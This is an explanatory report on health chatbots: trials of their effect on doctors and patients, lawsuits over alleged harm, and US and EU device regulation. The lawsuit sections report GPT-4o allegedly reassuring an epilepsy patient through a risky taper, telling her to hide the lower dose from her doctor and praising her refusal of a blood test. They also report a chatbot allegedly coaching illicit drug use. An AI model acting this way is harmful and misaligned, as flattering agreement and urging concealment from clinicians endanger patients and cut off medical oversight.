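Among doctors who stress their authority, the chatbot had little effect on tests, but prescriptions still fell by about 3 points, even though Chen and colleagues describe the effects in this group as largely absent. The chatbot's effect on prescriptions for traditional medicine and antibiotics was also concentrated among doctors who had prescribed more of them than their colleagues before the experiment.

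This pattern suggests that patients asked for different care and receptive doctors agreed. The researchers also consider whether doctors ordered the extra tests to protect themselves against less deferential patients who might complain or sue. The researchers find this less likely because the doctors who insisted on authority did not order many more tests. But they didn't randomize the doctors' attitudes, so receptive doctors may differ from the others in unmeasured ways.

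The doctors didn't change how they treated patients without chatbot access, and the difference between the two groups of doctors disappeared as soon as the experiment ended. But even among the 117 doctors who saw chatbot users, those patients made up fewer than one in ten of the visits studied. Doctors might change their general habits if most of their patients arrived with chatbot advice. The effect on patients may have lasted longer. Those from the access group who returned between October and December were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have a test at a visit, though the evidence for this is weak.

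### Better prepared but less satisfied

Among patients who answered a survey after the visit, 84.5 percent of those with access to the chatbot intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90 percent of those without it. Patients with access were also slightly less likely to describe communication as very smooth or to be very satisfied with the visit (83 percent compared with 86 percent), though the difference in satisfaction could be due to chance. Still, 84 percent of the chatbot users who responded called it very helpful. One possible explanation for the differences is that patients with access arrived expecting more discussion than a nine-minute visit allows.

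Only 13 percent of patients answered the survey, and the rate was lower among those with access to the chatbot, so these differences may partly reflect who chose to reply. The hospital's records are also more reassuring about compliance. They show that patients with access bought prescribed medicines and completed ordered tests about as often as other patients. These patients were also just as likely to turn up, so the chatbot doesn't seem to have replaced the visit.

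Of the doctors who saw patients with access to a chatbot, 25 percent felt that patients described their symptoms very clearly, compared with 19 percent of the other doctors. The doctors whose patients had access also found them less compliant. Only 171 doctors responded, so both differences are uncertain.

### Why the researchers don't call it good or bad

Doctors in China often overprescribe, especially antibiotics, which lose their effect on bacteria when people use them too much. If the missing prescriptions were unnecessary, patients benefited. But the records don't show which prescriptions doctors would have written without the chatbot, so some patients may have missed a drug they needed. An extra test can find an illness the doctor would have overlooked, or it can cost money and find nothing. Even lower compliance is ambiguous, because patients may be rejecting good or bad advice. Chen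 and colleagues therefore decline to say whether the net effect was good.

Return visits are the data's closest measure of health. They did not increase and may have fallen slightly, but the fall is no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for similarities between patients of the same doctor. Return visits are also a poor measure of harm, because patients who got worse might have gone to another hospital or stayed at home, and many in this rural area would have had to travel far to come back.

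If developers' legal worries shape the advice, they can affect treatment even when a doctor makes the final decision. A company that wants to avoid lawsuits and a hospital that wants the right treatment will often agree, for example that a patient shouldn't take unnecessary antibiotics. They are more likely to disagree about a useful drug with a rare side effect.

### Can patients sway the filter?

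A doctor often hears the chatbot's conclusion from a patient who already believes it, so she may not be the independent check on the AI that the usual argument for a physician filter assumes. Orson Xu, who led the experiment with skin photographs in section five, worries about this. According to Columbia DBMI, when a patient is convinced of a wrong diagnosis, the doctor has to find out what is really wrong and then talk the patient out of the chatbot's answer. Xu's experiment didn't include any such visits, but doctors in it deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own opinion. A patient who begins a visit with "ChatGPT thinks it's my gallbladder" may have a similar effect. In Sichuan, 81 percent of the chatbot users who answered the survey said they had told their doctor about it. A doctor could partly protect herself by asking about the symptoms before the chatbot's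 opinion.

In the second section's model, a receptive doctor would probably catch fewer of the chatbot's harmful answers (a lower *c*) but also spoil fewer of its good ones (a lower *n*). A doctor who ignores whatever patients have read avoids being swayed by the harmful answers but can still spoil the good ones. Which doctor is safer therefore depends partly on how often the chatbot is right.

Patients can also use a chatbot to give the doctor better facts, which makes the doctor a better check on the chatbot's advice. The Sichuan experiment can't separate this effect from persuasion, because a doctor who hears a clearer account of the symptoms may understand the problem better and so prescribe less, even if the patient never mentions the chatbot's warnings.

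Doctors describe both benefits and difficulties when patients use chatbots. In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, Korean psychiatrists described patients whose AI summaries saved time in short appointments, as well as patients who requested medicines a chatbot had suggested or checked the psychiatrist's advice against it. In *Barriers and Facilitators to Physician-Patient Communication in Chinese Tertiary Hospitals*, doctors distinguished between patients who used AI to understand their condition and those who treated it as a substitute for clinical judgment. *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient*, a survey of 393 physicians, found that about 40 percent thought AI tools were good for the doctor-patient relationship, while 29 percent disagreed.

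Some patients check the chatbot's answers against their doctor's, as supporters of the filter would hope. Patients in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* trusted a chatbot more when its answers matched their doctors' explanations and less when they conflicted. Burt Rosen, who has two kinds of cancer, told NPR that AI has changed his appointments because he no longer needs his oncologist to explain his scans (KIOS's *'ChatGPT saved my life.'* (2026)).

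### Questions instead of verdicts

Xu proposes that health chatbots should prepare patients to talk with their doctor. In his ideal system, a patient would arrive with what she had noticed, what she had learned, what was still uncertain, and what she wanted to ask. He also wants chatbots to tell people clearly when they shouldn't rely on an answer.

Google tested a similar tool in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), offering it to 5,960 US adults through its Google Health app between November 2025 and May 2026. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two followed a structured plan in which they asked about the upcoming visit, explained what was likely to happen, suggested questions for the doctor, and produced a summary to take along. One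 of these gave standard-length replies and the other gave shorter ones. The third chatbot, the control, had only brief instructions to discuss health and write a summary. The main analysis combined the two structured versions because their results were similar.

| | Structured chatbots | Control chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians rated every step safe | 93.7% | 96.4% |
| Clinicians rated every step comprehensive | 67.2% | 50.6% |
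| Patients felt prepared for the visit | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Patients felt confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |

The difference in safety could easily be due to chance. The three clinicians rated 272 completed conversations, so they never saw the 42 percent that patients abandoned. They checked, among other things, whether the chatbot told people with warning symptoms to get care immediately. The structured chatbots got a clearly positive rating for this in about 94 percent of conversations, which is good, but the rest could include a dangerous omission.

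Patients' ratings didn't correlate with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. A patient may therefore feel well prepared by a chatbot that left out something important. Tan and colleagues conclude that a fair evaluation needs both kinds of rating.

The analysis included only 802 of the 5,960 people, mainly because most never started a conversation and many others didn't discuss their health. This weakens the randomization, since the people who remained in each group may have differed. For example, 35 percent of conversations with the structured chatbots were about seeing a specialist, compared with 23 percent in the control group. The improvements in feeling prepared and knowing what to ask remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences. But every group used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether preparing with one is better than writing a list by hand or not preparing.

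The study also offers almost no evidence about the visits themselves. Two weeks later, just 59 people reported seeing a clinician, and about 70 percent in each group had raised the topics they prepared. Google, which funded and ran the study, did not collect the clinicians' opinions, their prescriptions or patients' health outcomes. The Sichuan researchers measured doctors' decisions, but their chatbot wasn't designed mainly to prepare questions. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches in real visits, which would be the best test of Xu's proposal.

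The questions a chatbot suggests can also be biased. Google instructed the structured chatbots to encourage patients to ask about alternatives, such as trying lifestyle changes before medication or having a less invasive test. These are reasonable questions, but asking them pushes the doctor toward less treatment. The researchers seem to have been aware of this risk, because they had the clinicians assess whether the suggested topics might inappropriately change a doctor's judgment. The clinicians saw few problems, but they reviewed only the conversations, not how doctors responded.

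Many patients also want more than a list of questions. Most of those who used the Sichuan chatbot asked what was causing their symptoms, even though they had an appointment the next day or soon after. People with no appointment have nobody to take a list to, and for some of them waiting would be dangerous. In a video quoted by NPR, Bethany Crystal says she asked ChatGPT about red spots on her legs, and it told her she needed "immediate evaluation for possible bleeding risk." She turned out to have a rare autoimmune disorder that lowers the number of platelets, the blood cells that help stop bleeding. She believes she might not have reached the emergency room in time if the warning had been less forceful. A chatbot that prepares patients for visits would still need to tell someone with her symptoms to seek care immediately.

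## What harm is documented among people who followed chatbot advice?

Several people have come to serious harm after following what they understood to be a chatbot's advice. In the best-documented case, a man poisoned himself with bromide, but his doctors never saw the chatbot conversation that preceded it. Three lawsuits filed against OpenAI in 2026 give more detail about what ChatGPT wrote, though their claims are still allegations. In all three, the patient had access to medical advice and went against it. Nobody knows how many other cases there are, and the reports of lives saved are based on similar evidence.

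### Bromide instead of salt

Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk's *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, describes a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbor was poisoning him. He had no history of physical or mental illness, and at first he reported taking no medicines or supplements. His doctors diagnosed bromism, or bromide poisoning.

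His physical examination was normal, but his blood tests were puzzling. Doctors routinely subtract a patient's chloride and bicarbonate from the sodium, and the result is normally positive. His was 141 − 126 − 36 = −21. The laboratory's chloride electrode also reacts to large amounts of bromide, a chemically similar substance, so much of the measured "chloride" was bromide. With help from poison control specialists, the doctors diagnosed bromism, or bromide poisoning. The man's bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per liter, while the upper end of the reference range is 7.3. Bromism was common in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter remedies contained bromide, and may have contributed to up to 8 percent of psychiatric admissions.

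Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. He stayed for three weeks and received intravenous fluids and an antipsychotic drug. Two weeks after he went home, he was stable without the drug.

As he improved, he told the doctors that he had used sodium bromide in place of table salt for three months. He had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and was surprised to find advice only on cutting down sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought the sodium bromide online.

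The laboratory result and the recovery leave little doubt about the poisoning. The evidence for ChatGPT's role is much weaker, because it consists of what a man recovering from psychosis remembered. Without a record of the conversation, the doctors couldn't establish what he had asked, what the chatbot had answered, or whether it had warned him. They inferred from the dates that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and thought the answer was probably about another use of bromide, such as cleaning.

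The doctors then asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride. The answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. In another test, reported in *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*, ChatGPT listed bromide only as a substitute in cleaning and disinfecting. The man could have received either kind of answer, and he may have applied one about cleaning or disinfecting to his diet. Digital Trends therefore goes too far in reporting that ChatGPT told him to swap table salt for sodium bromide.

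When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms of service, which say ChatGPT is not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition (*Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*). OpenAI also told Live Science that it was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice (*Diagnostic dilemma*, 2026). The chatbot's mistake may now be rare. Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, put the man's question to four chatbots and none repeated the mistake, though Illingworth found that their answers left things out.

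A doctor could most easily have prevented the poisoning before the man bought the bromide. Eichenberger and colleagues think it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have suggested sodium bromide to someone looking for a salt substitute. That is surely right if the man had asked a doctor about his diet, but it is less clear that having a clinician review the chatbot's health answers would have helped. A question about what can replace chloride looks like chemistry, so the answer might not have been sent for review. Even a clinician who saw the exchange would have had to ask what the bromide was for.

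### Scott Winters

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in July 2026. Unless another source is named, the details below are his account as reported in Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him*.

Winters began using ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, in June 2024. He first asked about geography, politics and the Bible, and later gave it his lab results and scans. It told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and drew up plans for supplements and eventually prescription drugs. In June 2025, he had repeated dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure, and once had to stop mid-sermon. ChatGPT told him he was safe and could recover at home in a recliner. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*, the suit claims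 it urged him to stay there until he had "8-10 more" episodes.

On the morning of July 13, Winters asked ChatGPT about pain in his groin, and its reply was that the pain wasn't dangerous. Later he developed chest pain and shortness of breath. Doctors found a massive pulmonary embolism (blood clots in his lungs), which he survived.

Winters offers two explanations of how the advice hurt him. In a press release, he said that he had serious symptoms of an embolism for six weeks and that ChatGPT attributed them to something else, which would mean the chatbot missed an illness he already had. But according to the complaint, doctors concluded that the clots probably developed because he had barely moved for weeks, which would mean the advice to rest helped cause the illness. Both could be partly true if small clots formed first and immobility led to more, but confirming this would require his medical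 records. The distinction matters for the physician filter because missing an existing embolism is a triage error, while weeks in a recliner would be a harmful treatment.

OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

A doctor's review would have been most useful in June, after the first dizzy spells. He needed someone to measure his blood pressure and look for a cause, and a doctor who read the advice to stay in the recliner could have objected to it. A review could also have helped on the last morning, because groin pain in a man who has hardly moved for weeks can come from a clot in a deep vein. His wife, a nurse, could have raised this and wanted him to follow medical advice, but he alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to withdraw from her.

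### David Rosenthal

Less is known about the case of David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) covered his suit in October. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, told him what doses to take, and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. He was hospitalized with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting the chatbot.

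The order of events in this case is weak evidence that the conversations caused the decline. Worsening mental health may lead a person to start asking a chatbot about medicines and stop trusting his doctor, so the decline could have led to the conversations instead. The full conversations might show which came first.

Rosenthal already had a doctor's advice and chose not to follow it. A clinician reviewing ChatGPT's dosing instructions could have withheld them, and Rosenthal would then not have had a second opinion supporting his choice. But he might have made the same choice anyway, since a review can't make a patient trust his doctor.

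### Bowen Wan

The evidence about the chatbot's role is strongest in the case of Bowen Wan, because a newspaper has examined her conversations with it. Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had had epilepsy since she was 14 and took 400 milligrams a day of lamotrigine, a drug that prevents seizures. In November 2025 Amazon told her she would lose her job, and she worried that the drug was affecting her speech and would hurt her in job interviews.

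The parents of a woman who died while tapering off a drug sued OpenAI on October 27, 2026. They allege that in January GPT-4o produced a schedule that took her from the full dose to nothing in about 25 days, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026). Bored Panda, a weak source, reports in *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* that ChatGPT first recommended that she consult her doctor.

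Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death* (2026) reports that The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT. As her dose fell, she described confusion, lost time and feelings like those of her earlier seizures. The newspaper counted at least 158 times she expressed concern about reducing the drug. ChatGPT repeatedly supported her decision and sometimes reassured her. On February 11 she asked about a headache, and according to the complaint, ChatGPT told her it was part of her brain's recovery. She died on or about February 12.

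The medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, in which a person with epilepsy dies with no other apparent cause. According to the complaint, the level of lamotrigine in her blood after death was about one-fifth of the lowest level that usually works.

Those findings fit her parents' account, but they don't prove that she would have lived if she had kept taking the drug. Roughly one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy dies suddenly each year, or about one in 12,000 each month, and some of them were taking their medicine. Wan's risk was probably higher than average because her epilepsy was severe, but a coincidental death in the days just after she stopped the drug would still be unlikely. The warning symptoms during the taper make coincidence even less likely.

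It is harder to say whether she would have stopped without ChatGPT. She had strong reasons of her own, and her right to stay in the United States depended on finding work. But she voiced doubts 158 times, so she had not made up her mind, and a firm answer to any of those messages might have changed her decision.

OpenAI called the case "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT, that newer models are better at recognizing when someone may need urgent attention, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. The company had removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on February 13, the day after she died. When IBTimes UK published *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, OpenAI had not yet answered the suit in court, and no court had ruled on the claims.

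The reply about newer models is partly reasonable, but the chat histories from four countries in section four don't show steady improvement with each new model. Most published tests also use a single question or a short exchange, so they would not show whether a model becomes more agreeable over weeks of conversation with the same person.

Wan's doctors had at least three opportunities to intervene, had they known about the lower dose. Her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, told the Times that he would not have considered taking her off the drug, given her history. She also had an appointment with a primary care doctor during this period, and her parents allege that ChatGPT told her not to mention the lower dose there. She declined a blood test that could have revealed the falling drug level, and the chatbot allegedly praised her for it. The doctors' control over her prescription didn't help because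 she could stop taking the drug without their approval.

### What a reviewer would have needed to see

Winters lived with a nurse and had test results to share, Rosenthal had a doctor, and Wan had a specialist, so these lawsuits don't fit the argument that patients use chatbots because they have no other source of help. The patients' doctors could not correct advice they had never seen. A rule that relies on patients to show a doctor the chatbot's advice would therefore have failed in the cases where the patient was hiding something.

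A clinician who reviewed the conversations directly would not have depended on the patient's honesty. In Wan's case, even a very light review might have been enough. As an illustration, suppose a clinician had read a random 2 percent of her messages during the taper. The chance of coming across at least one of the 158 messages in which she expressed concern would have been

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁸ ≈ 96%

By 2025 she was sending about 1,500 messages a week, according to the complaint. At that rate, the clinician would have had to read roughly 107 messages over the 25 days. That is a lot of work for one patient, but far less than reading every message. A system that picked out messages about seizures or missed doses would reduce the work further.

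A reviewer has many chances to sample a long conversation, but the woman with the sudden headache asks only once, so at the same sampling rate a clinician would have a 2 percent chance of seeing her question. Random checks could therefore protect people who rely on a chatbot for weeks, but they would do almost nothing for someone deciding whether to go to the hospital tonight.

A clinician who read the message would also need some way to stop the advice or reach the patient, and a patient determined to avoid doctors could switch to a chatbot without any review. Review would also let a stranger read conversations that, in Wan's case, covered relationships and disability benefits as well as health, and some people would stop asking for advice as a result.

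### Why nobody can calculate a rate

A rate of harm would require two numbers:

rate of harm = people harmed because they followed a chatbot's advice / people who followed a chatbot's advice

Nobody knows how many people follow chatbots' health advice or how many are harmed by it. OpenAI counts more than 300 million people a week who ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, but it doesn't know how many follow the answers. Kaicheng Yang and colleagues explain in *Nature Health* (2026) why the number of people harmed is even harder to find. As Digital Trends summarizes their paper, a doctor's advice goes into a medical chart and a drug's harmful effects can enter a reporting system, but a chatbot conversation may be accessible only to the user and the company. Doctors, regulators and independent researchers can't look for patterns in these conversations.

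Yang and colleagues point out that AI summaries and social media feeds also show AI health advice to people who didn't ask for it. Someone who acts on such a summary may not remember later that an AI system wrote it, so even a doctor who asks about chatbots could miss that AI advice was involved.

The published cases are also a poor sample of the harm. Doctors wrote up the bromide case because bromism is rare and a blood test can confirm it. If a chatbot reassures a man with chest pain and he reaches the hospital six hours late, his chart will show a heart attack and a late arrival, and nothing about the illness would make a doctor think of a chatbot. Lawsuits are biased differently, because lawyers mostly take cases with severe injuries and a conversation they can quote. Judging by the triage errors in section four, delayed treatment is probably the most common serious harm, but it is also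 among the least likely to appear in case reports or lawsuits.

The handful of known cases is therefore compatible with very different rates of serious harm. If one in 100,000 of those 300 million people came to serious harm each year, there would be 3,000 victims a year, compared with 30 at a rate of one in 10 million. Both figures are hypothetical, and the public record isn't enough to determine which is closer to the truth.

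Counting every bad outcome that follows a chatbot conversation would overstate the harm. Chatbots have so many users that some will have an embolism or die suddenly within days of asking a health question, even if every answer was perfect. To separate harm from coincidence, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use a chatbot, as the experiment in Sichuan did for doctors' decisions, but a trial large enough to detect rare deaths would be very difficult to run.

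Besides these three suits, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes a complaint alleging that GPT-4o coached a user on taking illicit drugs after ChatGPT had refused to. Eight US states have also filed suits alleging that ChatGPT harmed users, including teenagers, according to a Reuters report cited in Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). The number of suits depends on how many people believe they were harmed, but also on publicity and on how many lawyers are looking for clients.

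### What Yang and colleagues propose

Yang and colleagues want AI companies to give users access to their own chat histories. This would help in cases like the bromide poisoning, where the doctors had to guess at the conversation. But ChatGPT already keeps conversations in the user's account until the user deletes them, and Wan's 270,000 messages survived. The practical difficulty is getting the relevant part to a doctor in time. Nobody in an emergency department can read that many messages, so a short export of recent health questions and answers would be more useful than the full history. The patient would still have to agree to share it.

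They also want companies to build systems that flag harmful advice. Companies hold all the conversations, so they could find problems that no single doctor would recognize. The study of donated chat histories in section four suggests that a language model could do much of the flagging, though it might miss some dangerous answers. The proposal's weakness is that companies would be looking for evidence against themselves.

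A reporting system like the one for drugs would help with that if the reports went to somebody outside the company. It wouldn't show how often harm occurs, since doctors report only some of the drug side effects they see, but several similar reports can prompt an investigation. Winters and Wan had both used GPT-4o, and Winters went to the hospital seven months before Wan died. Winters filed his suit a year after his emergency, when OpenAI had already withdrawn the model from ChatGPT. If his allegations are accurate, a report in July 2025 could have given investigators a reason to examine how the model handled long medical conversations while people were still using it.

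Yang and colleagues urge policymakers to consider extending physicians' malpractice liability to companies whose chatbots give medical guidance. That would give the companies a financial reason to look for harm. It could also make chatbots more cautious about some topics than patients' health requires. The Sichuan researchers attribute the slant they found against medicines to this kind of caution.

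### Lives that chatbots may have saved

The clearest report of benefit comes from Bethany Crystal, whom ChatGPT urged to get immediate care for the red spots on her legs. Like Winters' case, hers includes a serious diagnosis, a quotation from ChatGPT, and a patient convinced that the advice made the difference. No one can show in either case what would have happened otherwise. Crystal might have gone to a doctor the next morning, and that might have been soon enough. Her account is as good evidence of benefit as Winters' is of harm, and generalizing from either calls for the same caution. The illness is better documented in the bromide case, because the treating doctors published the laboratory results, but what the chatbot wrote is less well documented.

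Benefits go unrecorded for much the same reasons as harms. If a chatbot sends a man with chest pain to the hospital and he arrives in time, his chart records only a heart attack that doctors treated promptly. He has nobody to sue, and his doctors have no unusual case to publish. Anecdotes, however, tend to overstate the benefits, because people are more likely to tell friends and reporters about a warning that proved right than about a night in the emergency department over harmless spots.

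The surveys can't show whether the benefits of chatbot advice outweigh its harms. Gallup asked users about both earlier detection and unsafe advice, but nobody checked their answers against medical records, and the survey could not include people who had died.

Comparing Wan with Cheryl Reed, the writer in Virginia, is more informative. Both suspected that a prescribed drug was causing side effects and asked ChatGPT what to do. ChatGPT gave Reed a plan for persuading her doctor, who eventually agreed that she could stop. It allegedly gave Wan a plan for stopping and advised her to keep it from her doctors. Reed's conversation carried much less risk than Wan's because Reed's doctor knew her history and could have refused. Reed may not have been better off without the drug, but her doctor would be watching for problems.

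The cases also differ in urgency. Wan could have waited several days for a neurologist to approve her schedule, and she would have stayed on a drug that was working in the meantime. Crystal may have needed her answer that night.

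## Where does the law require a clinician, and who answers for harm?

US federal law doesn't require a clinician to read a chatbot's answer before a patient does, but it regulates software more lightly when the advice goes through a clinician. Software that advises health professionals can be exempt from medical device rules, but software sold to patients for diagnosis or treatment can't. General chatbots have so far not been subject to those rules because their makers describe them as sources of information. When a chatbot harms a patient, there is often no doctor to sue, and courts hearing the cases against OpenAI have not yet established how much the chatbot's maker owes the patient.

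### The exemption for advice to professionals

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress excluded some software from that definition. The exemption, in the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*, covers software for "supporting or providing recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis, or treatment." The professional must also be able to "independently review the basis for such recommendations," and the maker must not intend the professional to rely mainly on them.

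The agency's current interpretation is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29. It is not legally binding. To qualify for the exemption, a program has to meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as repeated readings from a glucose monitor.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or published studies.
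- It gives its recommendations to a health professional, who makes the decision.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation.

The FDA says programs that give such recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device." One of its examples is a program that calculates an insulin dose for a person with diabetes. This program fails the third condition because the user isn't a professional, and the fourth because the decision is urgent.

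The FDA's definition of a professional includes nurses, pharmacists and social workers, whereas the AMA's "qualified human" has to be a physician. The exemption depends on whether professionals can review the program's answers, so the maker does not have to show that they catch its errors. OpenEvidence's links to research articles, for example, make a review possible even if a doctor never opens them. The FDA recommends telling professionals what data the program used, how its developers tested it, and which facts about the patient were missing.

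The FDA doesn't exempt software for time-critical decisions, because it expects automation bias to get worse when a professional has no time to consider other information. A program that warns a doctor of a possible stroke is therefore a device, even though a doctor reads the warning. A tool that warned of a bleed in the woman with the headache would also have to follow device rules, although a fast warning matters most for patients like her.

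### What changed in 2026

Critics of the FDA's 2022 interpretation, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it imposed conditions the statute didn't contain, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency replaced that interpretation on January 6, 2026, without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. A minor correction on January 29 removed a reference to urgent decisions from the discussion of the third condition, but urgency still counts under the fourth.

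The main change concerns programs that give a doctor one answer instead of a list. The FDA still considers a specific diagnosis or treatment directive outside the exemption, but it no longer intends to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. For example, a program can now recommend a single antibiotic, as long as a professional makes the decision. That may save doctors time, though a list reminds them that there are alternatives.

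Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, presented the revisions as a way to promote innovation in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the January 6 documents don't specifically mention AI. The January 29 text mentions it only in passing, as one of several methods that could produce a recommendation. The revisions didn't extend the exemption to software for patients.

### Why ChatGPT can stay outside the rules

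Whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended use. The federal regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR) defines this as the "objective intent" of the people responsible for the product's labeling. Regulators can infer that intent from what those people say, how the product is designed, or how they distribute it. OpenAI's statement that its health product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" is therefore evidence of intent but doesn't settle the question.

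Two students argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) that ChatGPT Health is a medical device despite its disclaimer. They write that OpenAI knows people will ask about a lingering cough, and that a product without safeguards against such use is intended for that use by design. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) supports part of this argument. It lists evidence of intended use that the FDA has said it may consider, including "consumer intent," internal company documents and a product's well-known uses and abuses.

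A missing safeguard is weak evidence of intent, because a company may leave one out for many reasons. OpenAI's training of its models to recognize urgent cases is stronger evidence, because it would be hard to argue that a product trained for triage isn't intended for triage.

But the FDA might struggle to win on that argument. The National Law Review, discussing an older version of the regulation, reports that courts have almost always judged a product's intended use by the claims a company makes when promoting it. The regulation has explicitly mentioned design only since 2021.

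The statute also exempts software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" if it has nothing to do with disease. The exemption covers answering a question about sleep but not one about a sudden headache. When a product has both kinds of function, the FDA may regulate only the medical one. The two are easy to separate in an app with a step counter on one screen and an insulin calculator on another, but harder to separate in a chatbot, where the same model answers both kinds of question.

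Even if ChatGPT is legally a device, the FDA can choose not to enforce the rules. MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools* quotes Makary, then the commissioner, on software that simply provides information, "like ChatGPT or Google." He said in January 2026 that "we're not going to outrun that lion," and promised only to guard against major safety concerns. By August the agency had an acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, so Makary's remarks are a weak guide to future policy.

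As a result, the rules may affect what companies call their products more than what they build. A company that built a careful headache checker and sold it to patients as one would have to follow the full device rules, while a company whose general chatbot answers the same question under a disclaimer has so far avoided them. Free the People's *Health AI Exposes Regulatory Rot at the FDA*, an opinion piece from an advocacy group, argues that the law punishes companies for improving their chatbots' medical abilities. OpenAI has kept improving its chatbot's medical abilities anyway, and has advertised the results.

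### What device rules would add

If the FDA treated a health chatbot as a device, its maker would have to register it, follow quality rules and report harmful events. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists these among the duties that apply to every device. The reporting duty would provide much of what Yang and colleagues want, because the reports would go to an outside agency.

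The FDA has classified most AI devices so far as moderate-risk, which generally means that it reviews them before they go on sale. The review covers the product as it is at that time. Significant changes can require a new application, and OpenAI replaces ChatGPT's models every few months. A maker can get planned changes approved in advance, but it has to describe them and explain how it will test them, which is harder for a new general-purpose model than for an adjustment to software that reads X-rays.

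By June 2026, the FDA had authorized about 1,450 AI devices, but apparently none that used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In March it gave "breakthrough" status to a patient-facing system from RecovryAI, according to the Congressional Research Service. That status is meant to speed up development and review, but it doesn't allow the company to sell the product.

In August the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments by October 19. The agency suggests testing a system's competence somewhat as medical schools test doctors, then confirming the results in clinical use. Scrutiny would depend on how much the system does on its own and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Systems for patients might need stricter controls than those for clinicians because patients are less able to recognize errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials'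 *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

The paper sets no rules, and FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that it doesn't address whether the agency has the legal authority for all of its ideas. The paper covers only products that are devices. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the agency lists unclear boundaries of intended use as a risk. Until the agency clarifies those boundaries, stricter rules for patient-facing devices could give companies another reason to sell a general chatbot instead.

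Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a product's status also depends on the purpose its maker gives it, so a disclaimer raises a similar problem. As adopted, the regulation's Rule 11 puts software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, which requires an independent body to assess the maker's compliance. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could do. Having a doctor read the output can remove these duties in the United States, but not in the EU, where the regulation has no general exemption for software that advises professionals.

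### California, Pennsylvania and Utah

US states license doctors, so they can ask whether a chatbot is practicing medicine even if the FDA doesn't consider it a device. Their answers differ widely, and the law firm Holland & Knight reviews them in Legal 500's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026, dated November 9).

California's AB 489, in force since January 1, 2026, targets AI that poses as a licensed health professional. A chatbot that doesn't present itself as one can comply and still give dangerous advice. Wan and Winters both knew they were using ChatGPT, so a rule against impersonation would probably have done little for them.

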